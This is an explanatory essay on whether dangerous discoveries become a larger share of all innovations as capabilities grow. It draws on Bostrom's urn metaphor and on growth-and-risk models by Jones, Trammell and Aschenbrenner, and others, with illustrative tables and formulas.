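# Do dangerous discoveries become a larger share of all innovations as capabilities grow?

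## What the question asks

The hazardous share of innovation is the fraction of all innovations in a period that are hazardous. A hazardous innovation is a discovery or technology that could cause harm above a stated threshold, through accident, misuse or ordinary use. As research grows, the number of hazardous innovations grows with it unless the share falls. Whether the share changes as human capabilities grow is a separate question, and the answer affects how reliable the past is as a guide to the risks of future technology. Philosophers have studied it through thought experiments about invention, and economists through models of growth.

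Suppose that one innovation in 10,000 is hazardous and that the world produces 100,000 innovations a year, ten of them hazardous. If output grows to 1,000,000 a year and the hazardous share stays the same, the absolute rate (hazardous innovations per year) rises tenfold, to 100. The table shows other possibilities. All the numbers are made up.

| What happens to the share as output grows tenfold | New hazardous share | Hazardous innovations per year | Compared with the original 10 |
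|---|---|---|---|
| Rises fivefold | 1 in 2,000 | 500 | 50 times as many |
| Stays level | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 10 times as many |
| Falls to a fifth | 1 in 50,000 | 20 | Twice as many |
| Falls to a tenth | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | The same |

A fall in the share of innovations that are hazardous is not necessarily good news, because their number can still rise. If the share drops by 80 per cent while the total number of innovations a year grows tenfold, there will be twice as many hazardous innovations a year as before.

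### The urn of inventions

The usual metaphor for this question comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* likens human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention and can't be put back once drawn. White balls are beneficial, and grey balls are moderately harmful or mix benefit and harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has drawn a great many white balls and some grey ones. It has not drawn a black one, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise technology policy.

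Nuclear weapons were a grey ball because a bomb happens to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have followed if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Physics students would eventually have worked out how to do it, and a few of the millions of people then able to destroy a city would have wanted to.

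The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, which is roughly the present world order, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal, and there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. The many people and states able to act also have a wide range of motives, and a few would be willing to destroy civilization even if it greatly harmed them. "Devastation" means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade.

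The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, whatever the proportion. It would be true of an urn with one black ball among a billion white ones, and of an urn that is one-third black. It also doesn't specify the share of grey balls, which are the only hazardous ones drawn so far. Someone could therefore accept the hypothesis and still believe that dangerous discoveries are becoming a smaller share of all discoveries. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

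The plain urn metaphor does, however, include an unargued assumption that the expected share of dark balls stays constant. If the colour of every ball is a complete surprise, the expected proportion of dark balls is the same on the thousandth draw as on the first. For that proportion to rise or fall, a ball's colour must be related to when people reach it, and Bostrom's own amendments to the metaphor allow for this.

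### What makes an innovation hazardous

A discovery can do harm that nobody intended, either in ordinary use or by accident. In *Life and Growth* (2010), the economist Charles Jones lists thalidomide, lead paint, asbestos and cigarettes as products that people first thought were safe or even healthy, but that did harm in ordinary use. Bostrom describes an accident in the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test. Physicists expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the device would contribute nothing. Most writers on engineered viruses worry mainly about deliberate misuse.

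An innovation is dual use if people can turn it to both beneficial and harmful ends. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* gives an example in each direction. The airplane made bombing possible, and American planners once considered using nuclear explosives for large civil engineering works. In a 1955 essay, the mathematician John von Neumann wrote that one can never "separate the lions from the lambs", and that any sorting of a technical field into useful and harmful subjects would probably break down within a decade. The economist Matt Clancy quotes the essay at length in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023).

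If von Neumann was right that nearly every technique has some harmful application, the dual-use share of innovation is close to 100 per cent in any period and can hardly rise, which makes it a poor measure for this question. Dual use is also different from hazard. A kitchen knife is dual use but not hazardous in the sense that matters here, and a discovery can be hazardous without anyone misusing it, as asbestos was.

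The danger threshold is the amount of potential harm above which an innovation counts as hazardous, and writers set it at very different levels. Bostrom sets it at the deaths of 15 per cent of humanity, which is well over a billion people today. He notes that this is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu as a percentage of world population. Clancy, who weighs the benefits of science against the danger of man-made pandemics, uses forecasts of pathogens that kill more than 1 per cent of humanity, or some 80 million people, within five years. Jones's model also covers ideas that kill a small, predictable fraction of the population each period, as lead paint did, and the threshold would have to be much lower still to include them.

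A high threshold for danger leaves too few cases to show a trend. Lowering it to include harmful paints and pesticides provides plenty of cases, but a trend among those may not hold for inventions that could kill a billion people.

The threshold may also move. Bostrom argues that a vulnerability created by an invention closes once protection against it becomes reasonably affordable. A recipe for a virus might therefore count as dangerous in a world without vaccines but not in one that can make a vaccine in weeks. If the threshold rises with society's ability to absorb or prevent harm, the hazardous share can fall even if what researchers discover stays the same. Either a fixed or a moving threshold is defensible, but a comparison between two periods is invalid if it uses a different kind for each.

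### Share, severity and likelihood

When people call technology "more dangerous" than it used to be, they may mean that a larger share of innovations are hazardous, that the hazardous ones can do more damage, or that each hazardous one is more likely to cause a catastrophe. These three things can change independently, even in opposite directions.

A count of hazardous innovations would give equal weight to two of Bostrom's imaginary cases that are similarly easy to carry out but differ greatly in severity. In the first, five semi-skilled people working for a year can build a single bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons. Terrorism would become a much graver threat, but most cities would probably survive, and Bostrom doubts that the case quite amounts to a vulnerability of civilization as a whole. In the second, a similar team working for a year can make a biological agent that can kill billions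 from one release, and Bostrom expects that civilization would probably not last more than a few years.

The hazardous share of innovations can fall while the likelihood that a new innovation leads to catastrophe rises. That likelihood, the hazard per innovation, equals the hazardous share times the chance that a hazardous innovation ends in catastrophe. Suppose the share is 1 in 10,000 and the chance is 1 in 1,000, so the hazard per innovation is 1 in 10 million. If the share then halves to 1 in 20,000 while better tools raise the chance of catastrophe to 1 in 100, the hazard per innovation rises fivefold, to 1 in 2 million.

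Economists' models mostly contain the share of innovations that are dangerous multiplied by the risk each of those carries, not the share alone. Jones's "Russian roulette" theory of growth, in which most new ideas raise consumption and each carries a tiny chance of massive loss of life, holds the hazard per innovation constant. The theory would fit a world with many mildly risky ideas or one with a few terrible ones.

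The severity of dangerous discoveries can matter more than their number. In Clancy's model, the benefits of science outweigh its new dangers as long as those dangers add less than roughly 0.15 per cent a year to expected mortality and cannot end civilization. If they might end civilization, the answer depends on how much the long-run future is worth and whose forecasts one believes. A thousand extra inventions on the scale of lead paint could leave Clancy's conclusion unchanged, while a single invention that might end civilization would overturn it.

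### What counts as one innovation

Calculating the share of innovations that are dangerous requires a count of all innovations, and the possible counts differ by orders of magnitude. Scientific papers are the easiest to count. The Association of American Universities, drawing on official US indicators, gives a world total of 3.5 million science and engineering articles for 2024. Even this count depends on which publications are filtered out of the underlying database. The *Technical Appendix* from the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics shows that the center's filters removed 177,578 publications for 2023, about 5 per cent, and left 3,275,079.

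Patent applications come in similar numbers. They reached a record 3.7 million worldwide in 2024, up 4.9 per cent from the year before, according to World Intellectual Property Organization figures reported in China Daily's *China Again World's Top Patent Filer* (2025). China accounted for 1.8 million of them, so a change in its filing habits could shift the hazardous share of applications worldwide even if the number of hazardous inventions stayed the same.

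Counting only major technologies gives a far smaller denominator and requires a judgement about which technologies are major. *Creative Accounting* (Bailey, 2005) describes a study by the physicist Jonathan Huebner that used a subjective list of 7,200 "significant" innovations since the end of the Dark Ages, alongside US patents per head. If ten of those 7,200 were hazardous, the share would be 1 in 720. The same share of a year's papers would mean nearly 4,900 hazardous papers every year, which is a very different claim. The numerator also depends on what is counted. The atomic bomb is one entry on a list of great inventions, but it relied on many papers and patents, and a counter has to decide how many of those were hazardous in their own right.

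Economists often prefer to measure innovation by its effect. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) notes that one "draw" from Bostrom's urn could mean a fixed unit of technology or a proportional rise in its level. A common measure of proportional rises is total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not account for. It grew by 8 per cent in the US nonfarm economy between 2017 and 2024, according to the National Science Board's *Translation to Impact* (2026). If each draw is a rise of 1 per cent, the United States made about eight draws in those seven years, during which scientists worldwide published millions of papers.

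The choice of unit can change the direction of the trend as well as the size of the share. Suppose that a 1 per cent rise in productivity once took a million papers and now takes two million, and that one paper in 10,000 is hazardous throughout. The hazardous share of papers has stayed level, but the number of hazardous papers per productivity step has doubled from 100 to 200. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that if technology has long grown at a steady percentage rate, a rise in the hazard rate (the probability of catastrophe per unit of time) implies that each proportional step has become more dangerous. It does not imply that each paper has become more dangerous, because many more papers are now published each year.

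### What "capabilities" means

The term "capabilities" is just as ambiguous. It can mean knowledge. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) argues that as people understand the world more deeply, they gain technologies with more power both to improve it and to damage it. It can also mean productive power, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, where the level of technology sets the most that a society could consume. Or it can mean the number of people able to use a technique. Sandberg thinks that achieving technological ends has generally become easier and more widespread over time.

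Knowledge of how a weapon works has often spread further than the ability to build it. The basic physics of the bomb spread across the world within a few years, yet by Bostrom's count only nine states had nuclear weapons more than seven decades after Hiroshima. This gap may be easier to close in biology. Clancy cites research by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that found the main obstacle to biological weapons has been the difficulty of the laboratory work, whereas a primary obstacle to nuclear terrorism was getting the materials. Better tools and teaching can make laboratory work easier. In New Things Under the Sun, his newsletter on the economics of innovation, Clancy worries that artificial intelligence puts frontier science within reach of small groups and of individuals without specialist training.

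As more people become able to use an old discovery, it can cross the danger threshold decades after its publication, even if nobody has discovered anything new and dangerous in the meantime. Whether to count it in the year it was made or the year it became dangerous is a matter of convention, but the choice can change the overall trend.

### What turns on the answer

If the hazardous share of innovations stays constant, the number of hazardous innovations is fairly simple to forecast because it grows in proportion to the volume of research. For example, if patent applications kept growing at 4.9 per cent a year, the yearly number of hazardous ones would double about every fourteen and a half years. A funder who made science 10 per cent faster would get 10 per cent more beneficial innovations and 10 per cent more hazardous ones each year, and could judge whether that was worthwhile from the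 benefits and harms of research so far.

If the share of dangerous discoveries is rising, a good record is a misleading guide to the future. Suppose the share was 1 in 10,000 in one century and 1 in 2,000 in the next. Someone who relied on the first figure would expect only a fifth of the hazardous innovations that arrived in the second century. Studying the first century's data more carefully would not help. Clancy argues in a newsletter that technology has so far done much more good than harm, and asks what science policy should look like if that stops being a safe assumption. Funders could then no longer defend faster science by pointing to the returns on past research.

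If the hazardous share of innovations falls, growth may be compatible with lasting safety. The 2025 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that where some risky technology already exists, the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. This result comes from protective technology and rich societies' greater willingness to pay for safety, not from any change in the mix of discoveries. A falling hazardous share would also make growth safer, but the yearly number of hazardous innovations drops only if the share falls faster than research grows.

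## How the share translates into risk over time

Whether civilization can go on innovating for ever and survive depends on the hazard per innovation. Call it p₁ for the next innovation, p₂ for the one after, and pᵢ for innovation number i. If the draws are independent, the chance of surviving n of them is (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ). Over an endless sequence, this product stays above zero only if the pᵢ add up to a finite number. (No single pᵢ may equal 1, of course.)

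### Endless draws

A constant p fails the test, however small it is. If p is always 1 in 10 million, the sum grows without limit, so catastrophe is eventually certain, and more research brings it sooner. With 100,000 innovations a year, the risk is about 1 per cent a year, and civilization has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. With 1,000,000 a year, it has the same chance of lasting ten years.

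Eventual catastrophe can be certain even if p keeps falling. Suppose pᵢ = 1/i, starting from i = 2 because a p of 1 would be fatal at once. The chance of surviving through innovation n is then 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (n − 1)/n, which simplifies to 1/n and shrinks to zero as n grows. If pᵢ = 1/i² instead, the chance is (n + 1)/(2n), which falls towards one half but never below it.

| Innovations reached | Survival if p is always 1 in 100 | Survival if p = 1/i | Survival if p = 1/i² |
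|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 10% | 55% |
| 100 | 37% | 1% | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| 1,000,000 | Practically zero | 0.0001% | 50.00005% |

Over the first ten innovations the constant risk looks by far the safest of these, and by the thousandth it is the worst.

If p falls in proportion to 1/i^k, the sum is finite only if k is greater than 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the same condition in calendar time. A hazard rate that falls as 1/t^κ leaves some chance of permanent survival only if κ is greater than 1. They use "survival" to mean avoiding human-made catastrophes and exclude natural extinction risks, which an estimate they cite puts below 1 in 870,000 a year.

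Even if the risks from successive innovations add up to infinity, catastrophe may remain unlikely for a very long time. If the i-th innovation has a probability pᵢ = 0.01/i of causing catastrophe, the sum is infinite, but the chance of surviving the first billion innovations is about 81 per cent. Over the next few centuries, the size of the risks matters as well as whether their sum is finite.

A falling hazardous share is neither necessary nor sufficient for permanent survival, because p also depends on how likely each hazardous innovation is to end in catastrophe. If that likelihood stays constant while the share falls as 1/i, p also falls as 1/i. Its sum over all innovations is then infinite, and civilization has no chance of surviving permanently. But permanent survival is possible with a constant share if better defences reduce the likelihood of catastrophe from each hazardous innovation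 in proportion to 1/i², since the sum is then finite.

These patterns look different when risk is measured per year, because innovations come faster as research grows. Suppose the total number of innovations ever made grows by 5 per cent a year. A world that has made i innovations then makes about 0.05i more in the next year. If each carries a risk of 1/i, the risks add up to about 5 per cent that year and again the year after. The annual risk can therefore stay level for centuries while individual innovations become far safer.

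### If technology runs out

There may be only a finite number of technologies to discover. If so, the pᵢ have a finite sum, and civilization has some chance of surviving them all even if p is constant, but that chance can be tiny. If p is 1 in 10 million, civilization has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 10 million innovations and about a 4 in 10⁴⁴ chance of surviving a billion.

If people draw every ball from a finite version of Bostrom's urn, they will draw any black ball it contains. Their chance of survival is therefore the chance that the urn contained no black balls at the start. The order of the draws affects when catastrophe comes and how much people achieve before it, but not whether it comes.

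A civilization can also make the stock finite by choosing to stop drawing. Stopping with balls still in the urn avoids whatever dangers remain there, but it does not reduce the danger from technologies people already have.

### State risk and transition risk

Bostrom distinguished transition risk from state risk. Transition risk comes from introducing new technologies and stops when innovation stops. State risk comes from having reached a given level of technology and lasts as long as society stays at that level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give work in a frontier virology laboratory as an example of transition risk, while knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons creates state risk. Some discoveries create both. A team that makes a new pathogen may start an outbreak in the process, and others can repeat the work for as long as the method remains known.

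Even if the hazardous share of new innovations fell to zero, the state risk from old ones would remain. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, point out that under a constant extinction hazard of m a year, extinction is eventually certain and humanity's expected lifespan is 1/m years. A hazard of 0.1 per cent a year gives an expected lifespan of 1,000 years.

For the same reason, permanent stagnation makes survival impossible in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of pure state risk. They imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might well be lower than today's, but people would have to relive the nuclear standoffs and biotechnological hazards of the past century. If the shock were repeated enough times, a catastrophe would presumably be inevitable.

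Cumulative state risk is the hazard rate at each level of technology multiplied by the time spent there, summed over all levels. Doubling the speed of progress halves the time spent at every level, so it also halves the total if the total was finite. If the total was infinite, a temporary acceleration does not change the odds of permanent survival, but a permanent one can sometimes make the total finite.

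Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the distinction to AI development. State hazard builds up with every month a company operates a model of a given capability. What Gan calls step hazard builds up with every gain in capability, however long the gain takes. Slowing down spreads the same gain over more months, so it adds state hazard without changing step hazard.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) gives figures for a similar split. In its reference scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39, and half of that hazard is state risk. If each level of capability had the same protection as before, doubling the development time would double the state half and raise the probability to 87.5 per cent, while halving the time would lower it to about 65 per cent. But a slower pace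 would probably improve protection, because safety research would have more time to make progress before each level arrived, and this would counteract the increase in state risk.

### The transition hazard function

In the December 2024 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner put both kinds of risk into one formula for the hazard rate:

δ = δ̄ × A^α × Ȧ^ζ × x^β

- **δ** is the hazard rate, here for existential catastrophe.
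- **δ̄** is a positive constant that sets the overall scale of the risk.
- **A** is the level of technology, measured by the most that society could consume.
- **α** is the elasticity of the hazard rate with respect to A. When A rises by 1 per cent and nothing else in the formula changes, the hazard rate changes by about α per cent. It can be negative.
- **Ȧ** ("A dot") is the speed of progress, in units of A added per year.
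- **ζ** is the elasticity with respect to speed, and cannot be negative. At ζ = 0, speed drops out and the formula describes pure state risk. At ζ = 1, doubling the speed doubles the hazard rate, and at ζ = 2 it quadruples it.
- **x** is the fraction of possible consumption that society actually enjoys. It gives up the rest for safety, either by paying for things like pandemic detection or by banning risky methods of production. At x = 1, society takes no precautions.
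- **β** is the elasticity with respect to x. It is above 1, so the first sacrifices reduce risk the most. With β = 2, giving up 10 per cent of consumption cuts the hazard rate by 19 per cent.

Like most such models, this one has no separate term for the hazardous share, so a high α could mean either that more innovations are hazardous or that the hazardous ones are worse.

Suppose ζ is positive and each draw from the urn adds one unit to A. If A grows by a fixed number of units a year, the draws become more dangerous over time when α is positive and less dangerous when it is negative.

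For draws that each raise A by a fixed percentage, Trammell and Aschenbrenner rewrite the formula:

δ = δ̄ × A^(α+ζ) × (Ȧ/A)^ζ × x^β

With this way of counting, and at a given percentage growth rate, the draws become more dangerous over time if α + ζ is positive. If α is between −ζ and zero, they become more dangerous by this count but less dangerous by the other.

### One world, two trends

With ζ = 1, α = −0.5 and no precautions, the risk from one unit of technology is proportional to 1/√A, and the risk from a 1 per cent step is proportional to √A. In the table, A rises from 1 to 100 and then to 10,000. The starting risk is made up.

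| Level of technology (A) | Risk per unit | Units in a 1 per cent step | Risk per 1 per cent step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 1 in 1,000 |

Each time A grows a hundredfold, a unit of technology becomes ten times safer, but a given percentage increase in A becomes ten times more dangerous because it contains a hundred times as many units. If hazardous innovations stay equally deadly throughout, the hazardous share also falls when measured per unit and rises when measured per percentage increase, and both measures are reasonable.

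Cumulative risk is the same however innovations are counted. In this example it grows in proportion to √A, so endless growth ends in catastrophe even though each unit is safer than the one before. With ζ = 1 and no precautions, cumulative risk is finite only if α is below −1, which means the risk per unit has to fall faster than 1/A. This is the same condition as for discrete draws, with A in place of i. It also means that the risk per proportional step has to fall. The trend per proportional step is therefore more useful than the trend per unit for judging whether unlimited growth is survivable, since the risk per unit can fall forever without making it so.

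### Russian roulette

In the borderline case, α = −1 and ζ = 1, so the formula reduces to δ = δ̄ × (Ȧ/A). Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that, without safety policy, this is essentially Jones's "Russian roulette" model. A given percentage increase in A carries the same risk at any level of technology and any speed. The risk per unit of A falls as 1/A, which is just too slow to keep the cumulative hazard finite as A grows without limit.

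If δ̄ were 0.05, for example, technology growth of 2 per cent a year would produce a hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year. Each doubling of technology would carry a 3.4 per cent chance of catastrophe, whether it took ten years or a hundred. Civilization would have a 71 per cent chance of surviving ten doublings, which is about a thousandfold rise in technology, and a 3 per cent chance of surviving a hundred.

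Jones asked whether people in such a world should keep innovating forever or stop once they consume enough. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under a large class of conventional assumptions about preferences, safety eventually takes priority over growth, and in some cases the best growth rate is zero. Stopping works here because the model has only transition risk, so technologies already drawn pose no further danger. Once the draws end, the total risk stops growing at a finite level.

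### What speed does to cumulative risk

In Jones's model the speed of innovation has no effect on cumulative risk. If society is going to play a given number of rounds of roulette, playing them faster does not change the odds of surviving them all. For the general formula without precautions, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add up the hazard over levels of technology rather than over time:

cumulative risk = ∫ δ̄ × A^α × Ȧ^(ζ−1) dA

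The exponent on speed is ζ − 1 rather than ζ because faster progress also means less time at each level of technology. Faster innovation therefore lowers cumulative risk if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ equals 1, and raises it if ζ is above 1. The table shows the effect of doubling the speed of progress through a given range of technology.

| ζ | Hazard rate during the acceleration | Cumulative risk over the same range |
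|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | Halves |
| 0.5 | Rises by 41% | Falls by 29% |
| 1 | Doubles | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | Rises by 183% | Rises by 41% |
| 2 | Quadruples | Doubles |

At ζ = 0.5, the acceleration raises the yearly risk for people who live through it but improves the long-run odds, so someone who looked only at the yearly risk would misjudge its long-run effect.

The main question is whether new technologies are more dangerous when they arrive together than when they arrive one after another. Two laboratory accidents in the same month might overwhelm a health service that could have contained either alone, in which case ζ would be above 1. If the risk from each experiment doesn't depend on what else is happening, ζ is exactly 1.

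Precautions raise the threshold. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suppose that a planner chooses x to balance consumption against safety. Under this policy, risk can rise at first and then fall as society gets richer. A brief acceleration increases the danger at each moment, and the planner responds with more safety. Once the planner has begun to take precautions, the acceleration lowers cumulative risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), where γ, here above 1, measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. With β = 2 and γ = 1.5, the values they use to illustrate state risk, the threshold is 5 instead of 1.

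This result depends on the formula's assumption that a single sacrifice of consumption reduces the risk from every technology that people are introducing at the time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that this fits only some safety measures. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases protects against any number of simultaneous experiments, but each laboratory needs its own safety equipment. They also cite Shulman and Thornley, who argue that actual policy on existential risk is far from optimal.

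Faster technological growth can even rule out permanent survival if protection improves independently of technology. In another of their examples, the hazard rate is A × x, and x falls as 1/(1 + t)² regardless of technology. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of permanent survival is about 14 per cent. If A grows as (1 + t) to the power of 1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance is zero. The argument for speed in the case of state risk thus depends on protection improving with technology or with the wealth that technology brings.

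### Slowing down and stopping

Slowing down differs from stopping because a society that slows down still reaches every later technology. If ζ is above zero, the December 2024 formula gives no hazard when Ȧ is zero, so a complete halt is always the safest path, even when faster growth is safer than slower growth.

In the December 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner look for the growth rate that minimizes risk, whereas in the earlier version they mostly ask whether an acceleration would raise or lower it. They also object to earlier models in which stagnation is perfectly safe. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, quotes the central passage. If the hazard rate is strictly convex in the rate of experimentation (ζ above 1 in the 2024 formula), faster growth raises transition risk. It also shortens the time people are exposed to state risk. The safest growth rate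 may therefore be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that existing technology carries a state risk of 4 in 1,000 a year and new technology carries a transition risk of 1 in 1,000 a year at today's speed, with ζ = 2. Assume also that nothing except speed changes these risks. If society moves at v times today's speed, the amount of progress that now takes a year carries a risk of 4/v + v in 1,000.

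| Speed relative to today | State risk (per 1,000) | Transition risk (per 1,000) | Total (per 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 8 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| The same | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Double | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Four times | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Eight times | 0.5 | 8 | 8.5 |

The safest speed is double today's. If the hazardous share then rises fourfold and nothing else changes, transition risk also rises fourfold. Total risk becomes 4/v + 4v, and the safest speed drops to today's. In this case, a rising share is a reason to slow down but not to stop.

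With ζ = 1, by contrast, transition risk for a given amount of progress is the same at every speed, so going faster always lowers total risk. A higher hazardous share doesn't change this, but it does make stopping altogether more attractive, provided that state risk is low enough to accept. People who agree that the hazardous share is rising could therefore still disagree about whether to slow down.

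### A hazard that grows with consumption

Growiec and Prettner model the growth of danger differently. In their model, an AI system runs the economy and does nothing to limit the side effects of growth. In one version, the hazard rate is ε × log C, where C is consumption relative to a subsistence level and ε is how strongly the hazard depends on it. This assumption is more cautious than using a power of consumption. When C goes from 10 to 1,000, log C triples, while a hazard proportional to C would rise a hundredfold. If consumption grows at a steady percentage rate, the hazard rate rises by the same amount each year.

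Even this slow rise makes extinction certain. When C starts at 1 and grows at a rate g, humanity's expected lifespan is √(π/2εg) years. With ε at 0.0001, that comes to about 560 years at 5 per cent growth and 229 years at 30 per cent. Growiec and Prettner also try a hazard rate that rises with consumption but never exceeds a fixed ceiling. With endless growth, it approaches the ceiling and stays near it, so extinction is certain here too.

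Faster growth reduces state risk, so people are more likely to reach any given level of consumption before a catastrophe. At 30 per cent growth, the chance of catastrophe before consumption has risen a thousandfold is about 0.8 per cent, against 4.7 per cent at 5 per cent growth. In the logarithmic version, however, faster growth also shortens humanity's life, because it brings people sooner to levels of consumption where the yearly risk is high. If extinction is certain in the end, the choice between slow and fast growth depends on whether one wants humanity to last longer or to reach a higher level of consumption.

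The logarithmic assumption also gives opposite trends under the two counts. If consumption keeps pace with technology and growth is steady, each year's hazard per proportional step keeps rising, while its hazard per unit of technology added eventually falls.

Growiec and Prettner calculate how strong the link, ε, could be before a planner acting for all of humanity would prefer to do without such an AI system. With growth at 30 per cent, a discount rate of 3 per cent and roughly logarithmic utility, the limit is about 0.0009. With a risk aversion of 1.5, which is closer to what most empirical studies find, the calculated limit is indistinguishable from zero.

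### Where the exponents come from

Economists have assumed the exponents in these models rather than estimated them. In the simulation in their 2024 text, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set α to 1 and β to 2. They chose these values and δ̄ so that the hazard rate would be about 0.1 per cent a year today, a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern, and would start to fall in about 25 years, which makes the graph clearer. They took their values for growth, discounting and γ from the macroeconomic literature, but none of those describes how danger depends on technology. Growiec and Prettner chose hazard functions for their shape, and Gan fits the AI scenario to the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project.

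Better data on the hazard rate alone would not fix this. When technology grows at a steady rate g, Ȧ equals g × A, and the formula becomes δ = δ̄ × g^ζ × A^(α+ζ) × x^β. Apart from any change in precautions, the trend over time then depends only on the sum of α and ζ. A world with α = −0.5 and ζ = 1 has the same upward trend in its hazard rate as one with α = 0.5 and ζ = 0. Yet doubling the speed of progress through a given range of technology would leave cumulative risk unchanged in the first world and halve it in the second. Distinguishing the two would require seeing how the hazard rate changed when technological progress sped up or slowed down.

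## Whether greater power makes more discoveries dangerous

The simplest reason to expect the hazardous share of innovations to rise is that tools keep getting more powerful. Suppose an innovation counts as hazardous if it could kill a million people. Very few inventions that relied on muscle power and fire could have done that. Inventions that use nuclear reactions, engineered organisms or worldwide networks could do it more easily. If power keeps growing and the threshold stays fixed, the share of innovations that exceed it should keep rising.

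### Von Neumann's argument

The classic version of this argument is von Neumann's. His 1955 paper *Can We Survive Technology?* argued that the effects of technology were becoming as large as the Earth itself. Industrial progress had brought cheaper energy, easier control and faster communication. Because human reaction times and habits set the pace of most activities, people used the extra speed to do larger things in the same time, and economic, political and military units grew. This was fairly safe from the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth, because there was always more territory to expand into. By the 1940s that territory was running out. Even the larger countries of western Europe had become too small to survive a major military defeat, and von Neumann thought that only Russia was still big enough.

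His most ambitious example was climate control, which he expected within a few decades. Thin layers of coloured matter spread over ice fields could melt them, for about the cost of building a railway system. A country that did this would change the weather in other countries, perhaps a quarter of the way round the globe.

Von Neumann also rejected the remedy of developing only the safe technologies. Attempts to separate military science from open science had worked for perhaps five years at a time. A ban on a harmful technique would have to last much longer and cover the whole world, and any country that broke it could gain a military advantage. Above all, he thought that techniques are both useful and dangerous because they give people power over their surroundings, so the more useful a technique could be, the more it could destabilize the world.

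Nielsen (2026) makes the same point about biology in *Which Future?*. Gene therapy often relies on viruses that can evade the immune system, so its designers have to learn how immune evasion works. Someone could use that knowledge to make a more dangerous virus.

Some of von Neumann's forecasts were wrong. He thought energy might be free within a few decades, and he expected the crisis to have grown far beyond earlier patterns by 1980. Neither free energy nor deliberate climate control had arrived by then. His general argument doesn't depend on those examples, but it shows only that benefit and harm should grow together, which isn't enough to show that the hazardous share of discoveries rises.

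### A threshold model

In a simple illustrative model, the potential harm of an innovation is c × X, where c is the power of the tools available at the time and X is a random number that varies between innovations. An innovation is hazardous if its potential harm exceeds a danger threshold T, so the hazardous share is the chance that X exceeds T/c.

Suppose X follows a Pareto distribution, a pattern in which a few draws are enormously larger than the rest. X is never below 1, and the chance that it exceeds a larger number x is 1/x^a, where the exponent a determines how quickly large values become rare. As long as T is at least as large as c,

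hazardous share = (c/T)^a

With a = 1.5, if c rises tenfold and T doubles, c/T rises fivefold and the share rises about elevenfold (5^1.5 ≈ 11.2). If T also rises tenfold, the share does not change.

Von Neumann's history fits this well. T kept pace with c while societies could still expand, but could no longer do so once they had filled the Earth. The share can grow even while T rises and society can absorb more harm every year. If c grows by 3 per cent a year and T by 2 per cent, for example, the share doubles about every 47 years.

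The size of the effect depends on how common very large values of X are. If X has an exponential distribution instead, they are much rarer, and the share is exp(−T/c).

| T/c | Share with a Pareto tail (a = 1.5) | Share with an exponential tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2% | 0.0045% |
| 5 | 8.9% | 0.67% |
| 2 | 35% | 13.5% |

Lowering T/c from 10 to 2 raises the dangerous share of innovations elevenfold under a Pareto distribution and about 3,000-fold under an exponential one. Lowering it from 20 to 4 raises the Pareto share elevenfold again, but the exponential share almost nine million-fold. With a thin tail, hazardous innovations start out extremely rare and then multiply rapidly as capabilities grow, so their rarity today is little reassurance about the future.

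The shape of the tail also determines whether trends in minor harms predict trends in major ones. With the Pareto tail, doubling c raises the share above every threshold by the same factor of 2.8, so counting harmful paints and pesticides would reveal the trend for inventions that could kill a billion people. With the exponential tail, doubling c from 1 to 2 raises the share above a threshold of 1 by 65 per cent and the share above a threshold of 10 about 150-fold, so the trend in minor harms would greatly understate the trend in the worst ones.

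If X has a maximum, the share is exactly zero until c is large enough for the worst possible draw to reach T. A long record without hazardous innovations would then be little evidence of how near the first one is. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Fires don't normally burn there, so the inhabitants would have no reason to fear them until they had learned a good deal of chemistry. By then, a little oxygen and a strong spark could start a fire that consumed everything in its path.

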